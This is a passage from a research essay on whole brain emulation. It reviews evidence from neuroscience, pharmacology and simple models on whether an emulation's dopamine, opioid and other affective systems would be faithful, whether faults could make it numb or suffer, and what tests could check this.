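However, normal feeding is weak evidence that dopamine levels are normal. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that restoring 10 per cent of the normal level in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, is enough for normal feeding. *Reduced Cortical Pyramidal Neuron Membrane Excitability and Synaptic Function in Parkinsonian Mice* reports that dopamine receptors become oversensitive in mice without dopamine. An emulation whose receptors can't adapt in this way might need more than 10 per cent.

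It is also unclear how much of the starvation is due to lost motivation. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that dopamine-deficient mice began eating about as often as normal mice, and ate for about as long, but took in less food. It concludes that they still wanted to eat. The mice needed a soft gel because they had difficulty with hard pellets, so clumsy movement may be part of the cause.

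Robinson and colleagues tried to separate movement from learning and motivation by giving the mice caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without dopamine. Ten mice first learned to press levers for food while on L-DOPA. Then only one of two levers worked, and blinking lights marked it. The five mice that stayed on L-DOPA learned to prefer the working lever, but the five on caffeine did not and were slower to collect the pellets they earned. The team also used a virus to restore dopamine to the upper part of the striatum in other mice, which then learned normally and worked as hard for food as ordinary mice.

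### Too little dopamine, or too much

Working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds, also needs dopamine. In 1979 Thomas Brozoski and colleagues removed most of the dopamine from part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys did almost as badly on a test of spatial working memory as monkeys that had lost that piece of cortex. Toshiyuki Sawaguchi and Patricia Goldman-Rakic later blocked one type of dopamine receptor there. Their monkeys made mistakes when they had to remember where a light had been, but not when the light stayed on.

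Too much dopamine in the prefrontal cortex also impairs working memory. In the 1990s Amy Arnsten's group gave rats and monkeys a drug that causes anxiety and increases dopamine activity there. The animals' working memory got worse, and dopamine-blocking drugs prevented this. A good score on a working memory test is therefore evidence that dopamine signalling in the prefrontal cortex is within a limited range.

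That range may still be fairly wide. Near the best level, the curve is flat. If the score falls with the square of the distance from the best level d*,

score = 100 − 100 × ((d − d*) / d*)²

then a dopamine level d that is wrong by 50 per cent costs 25 points, but one that is wrong by 10 per cent costs only 1 point. The test also concerns prefrontal cortex alone. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which matters more for motivation, could be wrong in an emulation that remembers perfectly.

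### Remembering an upsetting story

People usually remember upsetting events better than dull ones, so a memory test that includes upsetting material might reveal something about affect. In *Beta-adrenergic activation and memory for emotional events*, Cahill and colleagues (1994) gave volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline. The volunteers then watched slides that accompanied a story, which had an upsetting version and a neutral one. Lonergan, Olivera-Figueroa and colleagues (2013) describe both versions in *Propranolol's effects on the consolidation and reconsolidation of long-term emotional memory*. In the upsetting version, a car hits a boy and doctors try to reattach his severed legs. In the neutral version, the boy watches a hospital drill with a dummy.

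Cahill and colleagues found that propranolol impaired memory of an upsetting story but not of a neutral one. Tests that used only neutral material would not have detected the impairment. They also found that the drug did not work by making people respond less emotionally. If so, better memory for emotional material depends on a step after the emotional response, and an emulation that lacked this memory advantage might still be as horrified by the story as the person it was copied from.

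The effect is also modest. In *Memory for emotional material*, O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues showed the upsetting version to 36 adults and found that propranolol lowered blood pressure but did not affect memory. Lonergan and colleagues pooled ten experiments and found an average reduction in memory of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.74).

If testers pass any emulation that remembers an upsetting story better than the bottom 5 per cent of people do, a sound emulation would pass 95 per cent of the time, and one with a fault as large as the average effect of propranolol would pass 89 per cent. If an emulation had a 10 per cent chance of being sound before the test, a pass raises that only to about 11 per cent. A test using many different stories would distinguish the two better, provided that the original person had heard a comparable set.

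### The Iowa gambling task

In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994, a player picks cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but also carry large fines, so the player loses $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but carry smaller fines, so the player gains $250 for every ten cards. Most healthy people gradually move to the better decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tend to keep choosing the bad decks, although many score well on intelligence tests.

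Bechara and colleagues also measured sweating, and reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to pick from one, before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat before these picks. Damasio argues that the body's emotional responses steer decisions. If he is right, good decisions are evidence of working affective circuits, and any set of tests for emulated people should include the task.

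Critics have weakened both parts of this case. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may have been using ordinary reasoning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to learn a preference and then reverse it. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Other researchers found that people whose disease prevents most bodily responses of this kind can still do well on the task.

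An emulation could therefore pass by keeping a rough count of its winnings, or fail because it is slow to change its mind. The task may detect some faults in affect, but passing or failing wouldn't show much about how the emulation feels when it loses.

### Enjoying food without wanting it

Faults in affect can thus disrupt tasks, but the mice that starve beside food might still enjoy its taste. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in rats and studied 12 that ate nothing on their own for at least 17 days after surgery and were fed by tube. They measured how much the rats 'liked' various tastes with the taste reactivity test, which counts movements such as licking and gaping.

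The rats made as many 'liking' movements in response to sugar as normal rats did, and they made more when the solution was stronger. They also disliked bitter quinine, as normal rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals need dopamine to 'want' a reward, meaning to be attracted to it and find it worth pursuing, but not to 'like' it.

Jane Stewart had suggested another explanation for such results, that losing dopamine might have cut the forebrain off from the face, so the movements were only brainstem reflexes. Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving the rats a new sweet drink followed by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, the rats reacted to the drink with disgust, as normal rats did. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected can't learn this, so the forebrain was apparently still evaluating the taste.

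Only three of the 12 rats had lost more than 99 per cent of their dopamine in both regions the team measured. On average, the nucleus accumbens had lost 74 per cent. The remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure, though it was not enough to make the rats eat.

A stricter test uses mice that can't make any dopamine. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) found that these mice preferred both sugar water and the calorie-free sweetener saccharin to plain water. They started licking sweet solutions less often than normal mice and took fewer licks in total, but once they started, they licked faster and for longer. Consistent with this, mice with 70 per cent more dopamine at their synapses 'want' sweet rewards more but do not 'like' them more, according to *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003).

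The evidence that pleasure survives the loss of dopamine is mixed. Some drugs that block dopamine receptors make rodents lick a sugar solution in shorter bursts, as they do when the solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* treats this as a sign of blunted pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* objects that an animal has to approach the spout and choose to drink, so licking also depends on motivation. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Cannon and Palmiter's licking results. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* reviewed sugar-choice tests in rodents with dopamine damage and found no clear pattern. The taste reactions are the best evidence that pleasure survives, but they come from few animals.

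If Berridge and Robinson are right, an emulated rat that ignores its food has a fault in motivation, and its builders can't tell from this whether it would enjoy the food. If they adjusted its dopamine until it ate, they would have good evidence that they had fixed its motivation, but almost none that it enjoyed the food.

Even a test of motivation has to use the right task. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments in which changing dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when both were available without effort, but did alter how hard they would work for the one they preferred. Nishitani, Kokume and colleagues (2025) report in *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* that dopamine receptors also affect how motivated mice are to run on a wheel.

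### Replacing a chemical with its average

Builders could also get an emulation through many tests without simulating a neuromodulator at all. Suppose a neuron's response to an input u is

r = w × (1 + k × m) × u

where w is the strength of the connection, m is the level of the modulator and k is how strongly the modulator acts. A builder who knows only the average level m̄ can leave out the chemical and use a fixed weight:

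w′ = w × (1 + k × m̄)

The model's response is then wrong by w × k × (m̄ − m) × u, which is small when the real level is near its average. The next table uses w = 1, k = 0.5, m̄ = 1 and u = 1.

| Situation | Modulator level | Real response | Model's response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly drowsy | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 3% too high |
| Slightly excited | 1.1 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 3% too low |
| Terrified | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% too low |

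Testers who examined the emulation in a quiet room would see only the small errors. If they also adjusted the weights to fit data from calm animals, they might make this substitution without realising it.

The trick works badly for signals that matter because they change. Robinson and colleagues describe recordings in which monkeys' dopamine neurons fired in bursts when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, the neurons fired at the cue that predicted the juice instead. Many researchers think that these bursts carry a prediction error, which updates the value V that the animal expects after a cue:

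V ← V + α × (R − V)

R is the reward the animal actually gets, and α is the learning rate. With R = 1, α = 0.2 and V starting at 0, V reaches 0.89 after ten rewards. If builders hold dopamine at its average, there are no bursts, and V stays at 0. The emulation would still value everything the original had learned to value before the scan, but it could not learn about a new reward in this way.

The mice on caffeine are a rough biological counterpart. Caffeine made them more active in general, but they had no dopamine bursts and kept pressing levers without learning which one worked. But not all learning needs dopamine. In earlier experiments by the same group, mice without dopamine learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze, and Berridge and Robinson's rats learned to dislike a taste. Lasting fear memories seem to need it, according to *Long-Term Memory for Pavlovian Fear Conditioning Requires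 Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens*.

### Which systems do tasks check?

As with dopamine, attention suffers when the cells that release noradrenaline are either too quiet or too active. In 1999 Marius Usher, Gary Aston-Jones and colleagues reported that monkeys watching for a target made more false alarms when these cells had a higher background firing rate. A long attention test should therefore reveal a badly wrong rate. Propranolol did not affect memory for the neutral story, which suggests that some of noradrenaline's receptors could be faulty without much effect on an ordinary memory test.

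The brain's own opioid system is harder to check. In 1978 Priscilla Grevert and Avram Goldstein gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and found no change in experimental pain or mood. This suggests that a calm emulation with hardly any opioid signalling could pass even some pain tests, although the study was small and could have missed a modest effect. The brain can also suppress pain under threat. In 1981 Jean-Claude Willer and colleagues found that people who repeatedly expected a painful shock had weaker pain reflexes, and that naloxone reversed this. A test without pain or threat would make little use of this system.

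The table sorts these systems by how strongly a typical battery of memory, perception, reasoning and movement tests would constrain them. The order is a matter of judgement, and there is less evidence for the lower rows.

| System | Constraint from ordinary tasks | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine in learning from rewards | Strong, if the emulation must learn something new | Robinson and colleagues found that mice without dopamine did not learn which lever worked |
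| Dopamine in working memory | Strong for large errors | Monkeys do badly with too little or too much |
| Noradrenaline in attention | Fairly strong for the firing of its source cells | Monkeys make more false alarms when the background rate is high |
| Dopamine in motivation | Moderate, if rewards take effort | A tenth of the normal level can support feeding, and free choices barely change |
| Noradrenaline in emotional memory | Weak | Lonergan and colleagues found a modest average effect, and only upsetting material tests it |
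| Stress hormones | Weak | Cortisol can alter memory for emotional material, but experiments disagree about how, and a calm test causes little stress |
| Opioid tone in pleasure and pain | Very weak | Murata and Berridge changed 'liking' with an opioid drug, which a maze would not measure, and naloxone did not alter calm volunteers' pain or mood |
| Pain suppression under threat | Almost none | It acts mainly when something hurts or threatens to |

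Even the tasks in the top row can miss faults. In *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons*, researchers removed an ion channel from the dopamine neurons of mice. The mice sought rewards and preferred sugar as usual, but responded abnormally to stimulant drugs. An emulation missing the same channel could pass the ordinary reward tests and still give misleading results in addiction research.

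The systems also affect one another, so tasks have some indirect bearing on the lower rows. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports that mice without dopamine need more morphine than normal mice to tolerate heat on the tail for as long. They may get less relief from the drug, or they may be more sensitive to pain. Either way, builders who restored dopamine because their emulated mouse wouldn't eat might also correct part of its response to pain. But the mice still came to prefer places where they had received morphine, so the link between the two systems is only partial.

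Transfer therefore needs a separate estimate for each affective system and task. Suppose that each system has a one in ten chance of being right before testing, and that emulations always pass if the system in question is right. If only 5 per cent of emulations with faulty reward learning pass a demanding learning test, a pass raises the chance that reward learning is right to 69 per cent. If 98 per cent of those with faulty pain suppression pass the same test, a pass leaves the chance that pain suppression is right at about 10 per cent.

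## If the affective circuits were wrong, would the emulation feel less or suffer more?

Some affective circuits drive a feeling and others restrain it, so an emulation with a missing part could be numb or in constant distress. Nobody has built an emulation that could show which would happen, so any claim about how one would feel is conjecture. The evidence comes from people and animals that have lost a signal, but living brains adapt to such losses in ways an emulation may not.

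### What happens without a brake

Suppose that distress depends on a drive, such as signals from an injury, and a brake, such as the brain's own opioids:

distress = drive − brake

The table uses invented numbers to compare an original animal with two faulty emulations. The builders left the brake out of both. In the second, they then multiplied the drive by 0.4 so that the model matched data from calm animals.

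| Situation | Drive | Brake | Original's distress | No brake | No brake, fitted to calm data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Injured and fleeing | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Injured and resting | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Without the fitting, the emulation always suffers more than the original. With the fitting, it seems fine when calm, but it suffers four times as much as the original while fleeing and half as much while resting, so the same omission can cause too much or too little feeling at different moments.

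A living brain that lost a braking signal might compensate, for instance by making more receptors for whatever signal remained. An emulation can do this only if its builders have included the mechanism. Its receptors and connections would also come from an adult brain that grew up with the signal, so running it without the signal would be like a sudden loss, and without that mechanism it would never adjust. Experiments that block a signal in adults are therefore a better guide than studies of animals born without it.

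### Feeling nothing

The best evidence that the emulation would feel less comes from disorders of motivation. People with akinetic mutism, the most severe of these, are awake and can still sense and move, but they can't start to speak or act (*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*).

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe a related syndrome in a 26-year-old man. His circulation failed after a heroin overdose, which damaged his basal ganglia on both sides. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he spoke and acted only when prompted. He said he felt complete mental emptiness and had no emotions, though he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His anxiety was low, and his doctors couldn't provoke any emotional reaction.

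This syndrome is easy to miss because prompting temporarily relieves it, and almost all tests involve prompting. Fifteen months after the overdose, the man scored 99 on a reasoning test where the average is 100, and he could repeat strings of digits normally. He did badly on planning, mental flexibility and free recall, so a broad set of cognitive tests would have detected a problem. But those scores were a poor guide to his emotions. By three years, his ratings for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent, while his cognitive problems had barely changed.

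His case is only a rough guide to an emulation without dopamine, because he had lost tissue as well as chemical signals, and the dopamine drug levodopa didn't help him. Adam, Leff and colleagues had more success with another profoundly apathetic patient in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013). A stroke that destroys dopamine cells in the midbrain is closer to the emulation's case. According to *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, it can cause akinetic mutism, which responds to drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Such drugs may fail if the receptors are damaged. Builders could presumably revive a listless emulation in the same way, but only if it had dopamine receptors.

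The emulation would be less likely to recover without their help, because a pathway that was never in the model can't heal. Riveros and colleagues think the man improved because the lower part of his basal ganglia was injured but had not died.

But inactivity doesn't always mean numbness. Riveros and colleagues also cite two patients with damage to the ventral pallidum, one of the areas that contain a hedonic hotspot. One lost the ability to act spontaneously. The other, who had overdosed on methadone, developed what looked like severe depression, with hopelessness and guilt, although tests found no cognitive problems. Damage to the same small structure had very different effects in the two patients, though their injuries were probably not identical.

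Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, also provides mixed evidence. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* describes a study in which 34 of 63 patients became apathetic in the months after brain surgery. The researchers linked this to a rapid reduction in the patients' dopamine drugs, though that doesn't explain every case. Apathy can occur without sadness, according to *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012*. But *Apathy, Novelty Processing, and the P3 Potential in Parkinson’s Disease* reports that highly apathetic patients tend to be more depressed and anxious than others. An emulation that sat still and never complained might feel nothing, or it might feel terrible but be unable to start talking about it.

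### Does losing monoamines cause depression?

Reserpine, a drug for high blood pressure, blocks the pump that loads monoamines into vesicles. Enzymes then break the monoamines down, so neurons have much less dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin to release. In the 1950s doctors reported that some patients on large doses became sad, tired and suicidal, and recovered when they stopped taking it. These reports helped inspire the theory that depression comes from a shortage of monoamines. If the reports were right, an emulation without monoamines might be depressed from the start.

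The evidence turned out to be much weaker than the drug's reputation. Strawbridge, Javed and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of reserpine on depression*, reviewed 35 studies:

| Overall finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Possible depressive effect | 11 |
| No effect | 13 |
| Possible antidepressant effect | 11 |

Reviewers judged 30 of the 35 reserpine studies to be at high risk of bias. The five better studies were all small. Three suggested that reserpine helped with depression, and two suggested that it caused depression. In one trial, 18 healthy volunteers took reserpine, another drug or a placebo for a week. Depression scores rose most on reserpine, but only to an average of 3.3 on a scale where anything up to 7 usually counts as normal.

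Reserpine may still have harmed some people. Among patients without a psychiatric illness, the pooled rate of depression was 23 per cent on reserpine and 1 per cent on placebo. The placebo figure comes from only six studies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the apparent depression could also have been akathisia, an intense inner restlessness. Reserpine is known to cause akathisia, which doctors easily mistake for a mood disorder.

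These results count against the simple prediction that an emulation without monoamines would be depressed, but they don't show that it would be fine. Reserpine patients kept some of their monoamines and their brains had weeks to adjust, while an emulation could have none and never adjust. It might be sad, restless or blank, and we can't tell which from the reserpine studies.

### Opioids and the pathways that damp pain

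Opioids dull the unpleasantness of pain, but an emulation without them would not necessarily suffer more. Grevert and Goldstein found that blocking opioid receptors with naloxone had little effect on calm volunteers. The effect is clearer in animals that are already upset. In 1978 Barbara Herman and Jaak Panksepp separated young guinea pigs from their mothers, and the animals cried more after naloxone and less after morphine.

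Deleting the receptor can have the opposite effect. In 2004 Anna Moles and colleagues found that mouse pups born without the mu receptor, the main target of morphine, called less than normal pups when separated from their mothers, although they still called when cold. The researchers concluded that the pups were less attached to their mothers. Perhaps a pup that has never found its mother's company rewarding misses it less. An emulated adult would already have its attachments, so I'd expect it to be more like the guinea pigs on naloxone. This is only a guess, because the species and methods differ so much.

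The brain also controls pain through fibres that run from the periaqueductal gray via the lower brainstem to the spinal cord. In the 1960s Patrick Wall cooled the spinal cords of cats to block signals from the brain, and cells below the block responded more strongly to skin stimulation. If a model of the brain and spinal cord lacked these fibres, a light touch might hurt.

But some of the descending fibres amplify pain. In 2001 Frank Porreca and colleagues destroyed certain cells in the lower brainstem of rats, and those rats did not stay hypersensitive after a nerve injury, while other rats did. A model with no descending system could therefore feel too much pain from a fresh wound and too little from an old one.

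### A body that sends no signals

Builders who leave out part of the body have to decide what input the brain receives in its place. The brain can respond to an input of zero as it would to an emergency, so zero is not necessarily a neutral choice.

Leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, signals to the brain that the body has energy in store. The few children born unable to make it are constantly and intensely hungry, however much fat they carry, because their brains respond as if they were starving. In 1999 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues reported that leptin injections greatly reduced one such girl's appetite. These children had lacked leptin all their lives and had not adapted, so they are unusually good evidence of what happens when a signal is missing from the start. An emulation with its leptin fixed at zero might always be ravenous, and simulated food might not help for long.

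A missing signal from the lungs could make an emulation suffer more. In 1992 Harold Manning and colleagues studied people with paralysis who depended on ventilators. When the machine gave smaller breaths, they felt a stronger hunger for air, even though the carbon dioxide in their blood stayed the same. Signals from the expanding lungs apparently help suppress this feeling. If an emulation's brainstem received a normal carbon dioxide level and no signal from the lungs, it might feel that it was suffocating. If the carbon dioxide level were also zero, it might feel no need to breathe at all.

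Other missing signals may matter less. In the 1960s George Hohmann interviewed men with spinal cord injuries, and many said their anger and fear had weakened. Later studies mostly found that such injuries leave strong emotions intact. But people with these injuries still have hormones and a working vagus nerve, so they are much less cut off from their bodies than an emulation without a body would be.

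Faults like these could also keep an emulation in one mood. A living brain becomes less sensitive to a constant dose of an opioid. An emulation with a fixed opioid level that didn't adapt this way might stay contented whatever happened to it, just as one with a fixed hunger signal might never feel full. The closest human case is probably the lasting depression that Sabolek's patient had under constant stimulation.

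### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg's principle of analogy treats an emulated animal as if it could suffer like the original. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he proposed giving such animals virtual painkillers. He told Live Science that researchers could either do this or leave the pain systems out.

A simulated drug works only if the model contains what the drug acts on. Morphine relieves pain partly by inhibiting cells in the periaqueductal gray that normally hold back the descending pathway. The pathway then becomes more active and damps pain signals in the spinal cord. To reproduce this, a model needs:

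- opioid receptors on the right cells
- ongoing activity in those cells, so that there is something to inhibit
- the descending pathway
- a spinal cord, or something that does the same job

Shiu's fly model would fail the second requirement, since its neurons don't fire until something excites them. Many models would fail the first, because a wiring diagram doesn't show receptors. In 1996 Hans Matthes, Brigitte Kieffer and colleagues found that morphine did not relieve pain in mice without the mu receptor. Simulated morphine would presumably also fail in an emulated mouse without that receptor, and the people running the emulation might wrongly believe they had relieved its pain.

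Morphine is also least reliable as a safeguard for the emulated animals that need it most. If an emulated mouse responds properly to morphine, much of its opioid system must work, so its own opioids can probably reduce its pain too. A mouse without a working opioid system may be in more pain, which morphine can't relieve.

Sandberg points out in reply that software doesn't need a drug. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he predicts that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones. "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain," he says. If a researcher pinches a simulated tail, the program can fail to pass the signal on. This needs no opioid receptors and would be more precise than any anaesthetic. It should work well for pain that starts in the simulated body.

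Blocking input from the body wouldn't stop pain that starts in the brain. Some people develop severe pain after a stroke in the thalamus, and many amputees feel pain in the missing limb. If the circuits that normally suppress pain were faulty, an emulation might be in pain even without input from its body. Its builders would then have to find and silence the cells in the emulated brain that produce the pain. If they silenced cells in the cortex that also serve attention or decisions, they would change those functions too.

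Opioids can contribute to a lack of pain even when the signal seems to be blocked at its source. People born without a working version of Nav1.7, a sodium channel in pain-sensing nerves, feel no pain. In 2015, Michael Minett, John Wood and colleagues gave one such woman naloxone, which blocks opioids, and she began to feel pain. Her nerves had apparently been carrying some of the signal, and her own opioids had been suppressing it. Builders who deleted the same channel from an emulation without opioids might get much less relief than they expected.

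Ars Technica also objects that pain is not the only way an animal can suffer. This seems right, because blocking pain would not help an emulation that was frightened, starving or short of breath, and Bejjani's patient was in despair without being in pain. Sandberg's proposal is a good way to prevent suffering that an experimenter would otherwise cause on purpose, but it offers much less protection against suffering that the builders cause by mistake.

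People already debate whether to breed laboratory animals that feel less pain. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* argues that an animal's abilities, its flourishing and its death matter too, and the same could be said of a painless emulation. There is also a practical problem, because researchers can't study pain or test painkillers in an animal whose pain they have removed.

### Disorders with no natural counterpart

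Linssen and Koene warn that a cheap emulation might develop mental disorders not found in nature. They cite *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023), but in that paper Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that a whole brain emulation will be prone to the same disorders as human brains, because by definition it reproduces all the brain's mental functions. Their conclusion is about faithful emulations of healthy people, and they exclude partial emulations. They mention that flaws introduced during building might also count as disorders, but set the idea aside.

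The claim about new disorders is therefore a conjecture by Linssen and Koene, with no evidence so far. It is still plausible, because software can fail in ways that tissue can't. They give one example, though not as a cause of mental illness. A simulation advances in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons can start firing in unison when the real ones would not. Shorter steps reduce the effect but need more computing power, so an emulation run with limited computing power is more likely to have it. Excessive synchrony in a living brain can mean a seizure. Nobody knows what a mild, permanent version across the whole brain would feel like, or whether it would feel like anything.

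Linssen and Koene also suggest that running an emulation for a long time at low fidelity could damage it. This damage would be hard to detect with the tests they recommend, which are done straight after the upload. Sandberg goes further, telling Ars Technica that software might experience "something even worse than suffering". This is speculation, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it, but a missing lung signal would be enough to cause an ordinary torment such as endless air hunger.

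Chomanski describes a related worry from several philosophers, that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale without researchers ever finding out. Copying makes this more serious, because a mistake in a popular emulation would affect every copy rather than one patient, as a rare brain injury does. Switching the copies off might not be an acceptable remedy. In a passage quoted by MercatorNet, Sandberg argues that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to an equivalent emulation, and that we could end up with many emulated patients to look after.

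## What evidence would show that the affective circuits are right?

The most useful tests are ones that an emulation with faulty affective circuits would usually fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an emulation's affective circuits are accurate. The percentages in this table are illustrative.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulations that pass | 90% | 90% |
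| Inaccurate emulations that pass | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that the circuits are accurate after a pass | 36% | 66% |
| Chance that the circuits are accurate after a fail | 13% | 5% |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 emulations are accurate. On the easy test, 270 of the accurate emulations pass, but so do 490 of the 700 inaccurate ones, so only 36% of the emulations that pass are accurate. On the hard test, the same number of accurate emulations pass but only 140 inaccurate ones do, which raises the share to 66%.

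Passing a second hard test would raise the chance to about 90 per cent if that test caught different faults from the first. But if the 140 faulty emulations that passed the first test would all pass the second for the same reason, passing the second would not change the chance, so ten maze tests may provide little more evidence than one.

### Errors that go together

Errors in different parts of an emulation tend to occur together when those parts share data, software or parameters. Using the wrong firing threshold for every neuron would probably spoil vision and movement as well as mood, and the builders would notice. The review *Connectomes* points out that errors in predicted neurotransmitters also carry over into the simulated activity.

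However, a model can perform a task well even with a large shared error. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* treats a group of cells in the fly's smell system as strongly excitatory. In living flies, these cells act largely through electrical synapses, which the connectome doesn't record. Once the model's smell system was active, about two thirds of its Kenyon cells, which encode odours, kept firing even without a smell. In real flies, only 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. The virtual fly still reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in its arenas.

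A learning test revealed the problem because it included a control in which the virtual flies received punishment without the odour. The team first paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakened the Kenyon cells' output synapses. All 20 flies reached the odour before this training, and none did afterwards. But none reached it after punishment alone either, so the avoidance did not show that the flies had learned to associate the odour with punishment. The team then reduced the output of the troublesome cells to 15 per cent of its original strength. After that, punishment alone had no effect, while punishment paired with the odour still made all 20 flies avoid it.

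### Errors that come apart

If builders add affect as a separate part, an emulation's success at other tasks is little evidence that its affect is right. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to a fly model like Shiu's. The model has no sensors for pain or shock, so Asis delivered punishment by making 12 dopamine neurons fire at about 100 spikes a second. After 30 pairings of an odour with this punishment, the response to that odour in the neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their responses to two other odours changed little.

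This is good evidence that the fly's wiring can keep odours apart well enough for learning, though Asis had to adjust some of the connections first. The programmer supplied the step that registers harm, so the result doesn't show how a fly does it. Asis couldn't test learning from rewards, because at the model's settings sugar didn't activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward.

The model can also learn to avoid an odour in more than one way. Asis normally dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, and then only the neurons that promote approach changed. When Asis kept those connections, the neurons that promote avoidance also became more active. Checking only whether the fly avoided the odour would not distinguish these two mechanisms.

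Passing a test is even less informative if the model was fitted to it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe using the same recordings to set a model's parameters and then to check its accuracy. Builders can reduce this problem by holding back some data and writing down the pass mark in advance. The team that built the brain-and-nerve-cord model did this for 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and only seven met every criterion. The team also predicted in writing that bitter taste would not suppress feeding in the model, but it did. Their successes are easier to believe because they reported these failures and the mistaken prediction.

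### Breaking emulations on purpose

The 20 per cent figure for the hard test is invented, but testers could estimate the real one. They could damage the affective circuits of their best emulation in many different ways and count how many damaged versions still pass. If none of 20 passed, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true pass rate for that kind of damage was below about 14 per cent.

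The damage has to resemble mistakes that builders might make. The brain-and-nerve-cord team compared each pathway with a version of the network with shuffled connections. That is a good check on whether the wiring matters, but the shuffling nearly silenced the part of the brain that learns about odours. A test that detects such drastic damage could easily miss a dopamine signal that fades twice as fast as it should. More realistic faults include a missing receptor, a modulator fixed at its average level, and a stress hormone that never falls. If emulated mice can feel, some of these faults might make them suffer, which is a good reason to start with worms.

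### Drugs and hormones

In a drug challenge, testers give an animal a drug, measure how its behaviour and brain activity change, and simulate the same doses in the emulation. An emulation that lacks the drug's receptors should fail to reproduce those changes. Testers can do the same with hormones. An emulation of a woman with premenstrual dysphoric disorder should have lower moods when its simulated ovarian hormones return, while an emulation of a woman without the disorder should not.

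One dose isn't enough. A simple formula for a drug's effect is

effect = E × d / (d + K)

where d is the dose, E is the largest possible effect, and K is the dose that produces half of it. Suppose the animal has E = 100 and K = 1, while a faulty emulation has E = 200 and K = 3.

| Dose | Effect in the animal | Effect in the faulty emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 154 |

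At the middle dose the emulation looks perfect. At a high dose its response is far too strong.

Researchers already simulate some drug effects in models of large parts of the brain. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) review a model that imitates anaesthesia by changing how long signals last at certain synapses and how quickly neurons tire. They caution that a match in overall brain activity doesn't identify a unique molecular cause. They also note that "whole-brain" models of this kind usually represent only the cortex, so a good match would not show that the brainstem was right.

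The testers should work out from laboratory measurements which receptors the drug binds and how strongly, change only those receptors in the model, and then check whether the emulation behaves like a drugged animal. If they instead adjust the emulation until it behaves that way, it will pass the test even if its affective circuits are wrong.

### Removing one signal

Testers could also delete a chemical signal from the emulation and compare the resulting change in behavior with the change seen in an animal that lacks the same signal. If worms without a certain peptide explore half as much as normal worms, the emulation should also explore half as much once the peptide is removed. If its builders have replaced a neuromodulator with fixed connection weights, the emulation fails the test because there is no signal to delete.

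Worms are well suited to this test. *Advances in drug addiction research using Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that many mutant strains exist and that the worm shares several transmitter systems with mammals, including dopamine and serotonin. Researchers also know the genes behind these systems. *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* lists the gene *cat-2* as the marker for dopamine, which the worm uses in sensing touch and in learning to ignore repeated stimuli. Removing dopamine from a worm model that includes it should impair this learning about as much as the *cat-2* mutation does in real worms.

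Randi and colleagues have come closest so far, by comparing their wiring-based model with mutant worms that release few peptides and monoamines. But the model never included these signals, so the team removed them only from the worms. A full test would need a model that fits normal worms with the peptides switched on and the mutants with them switched off.

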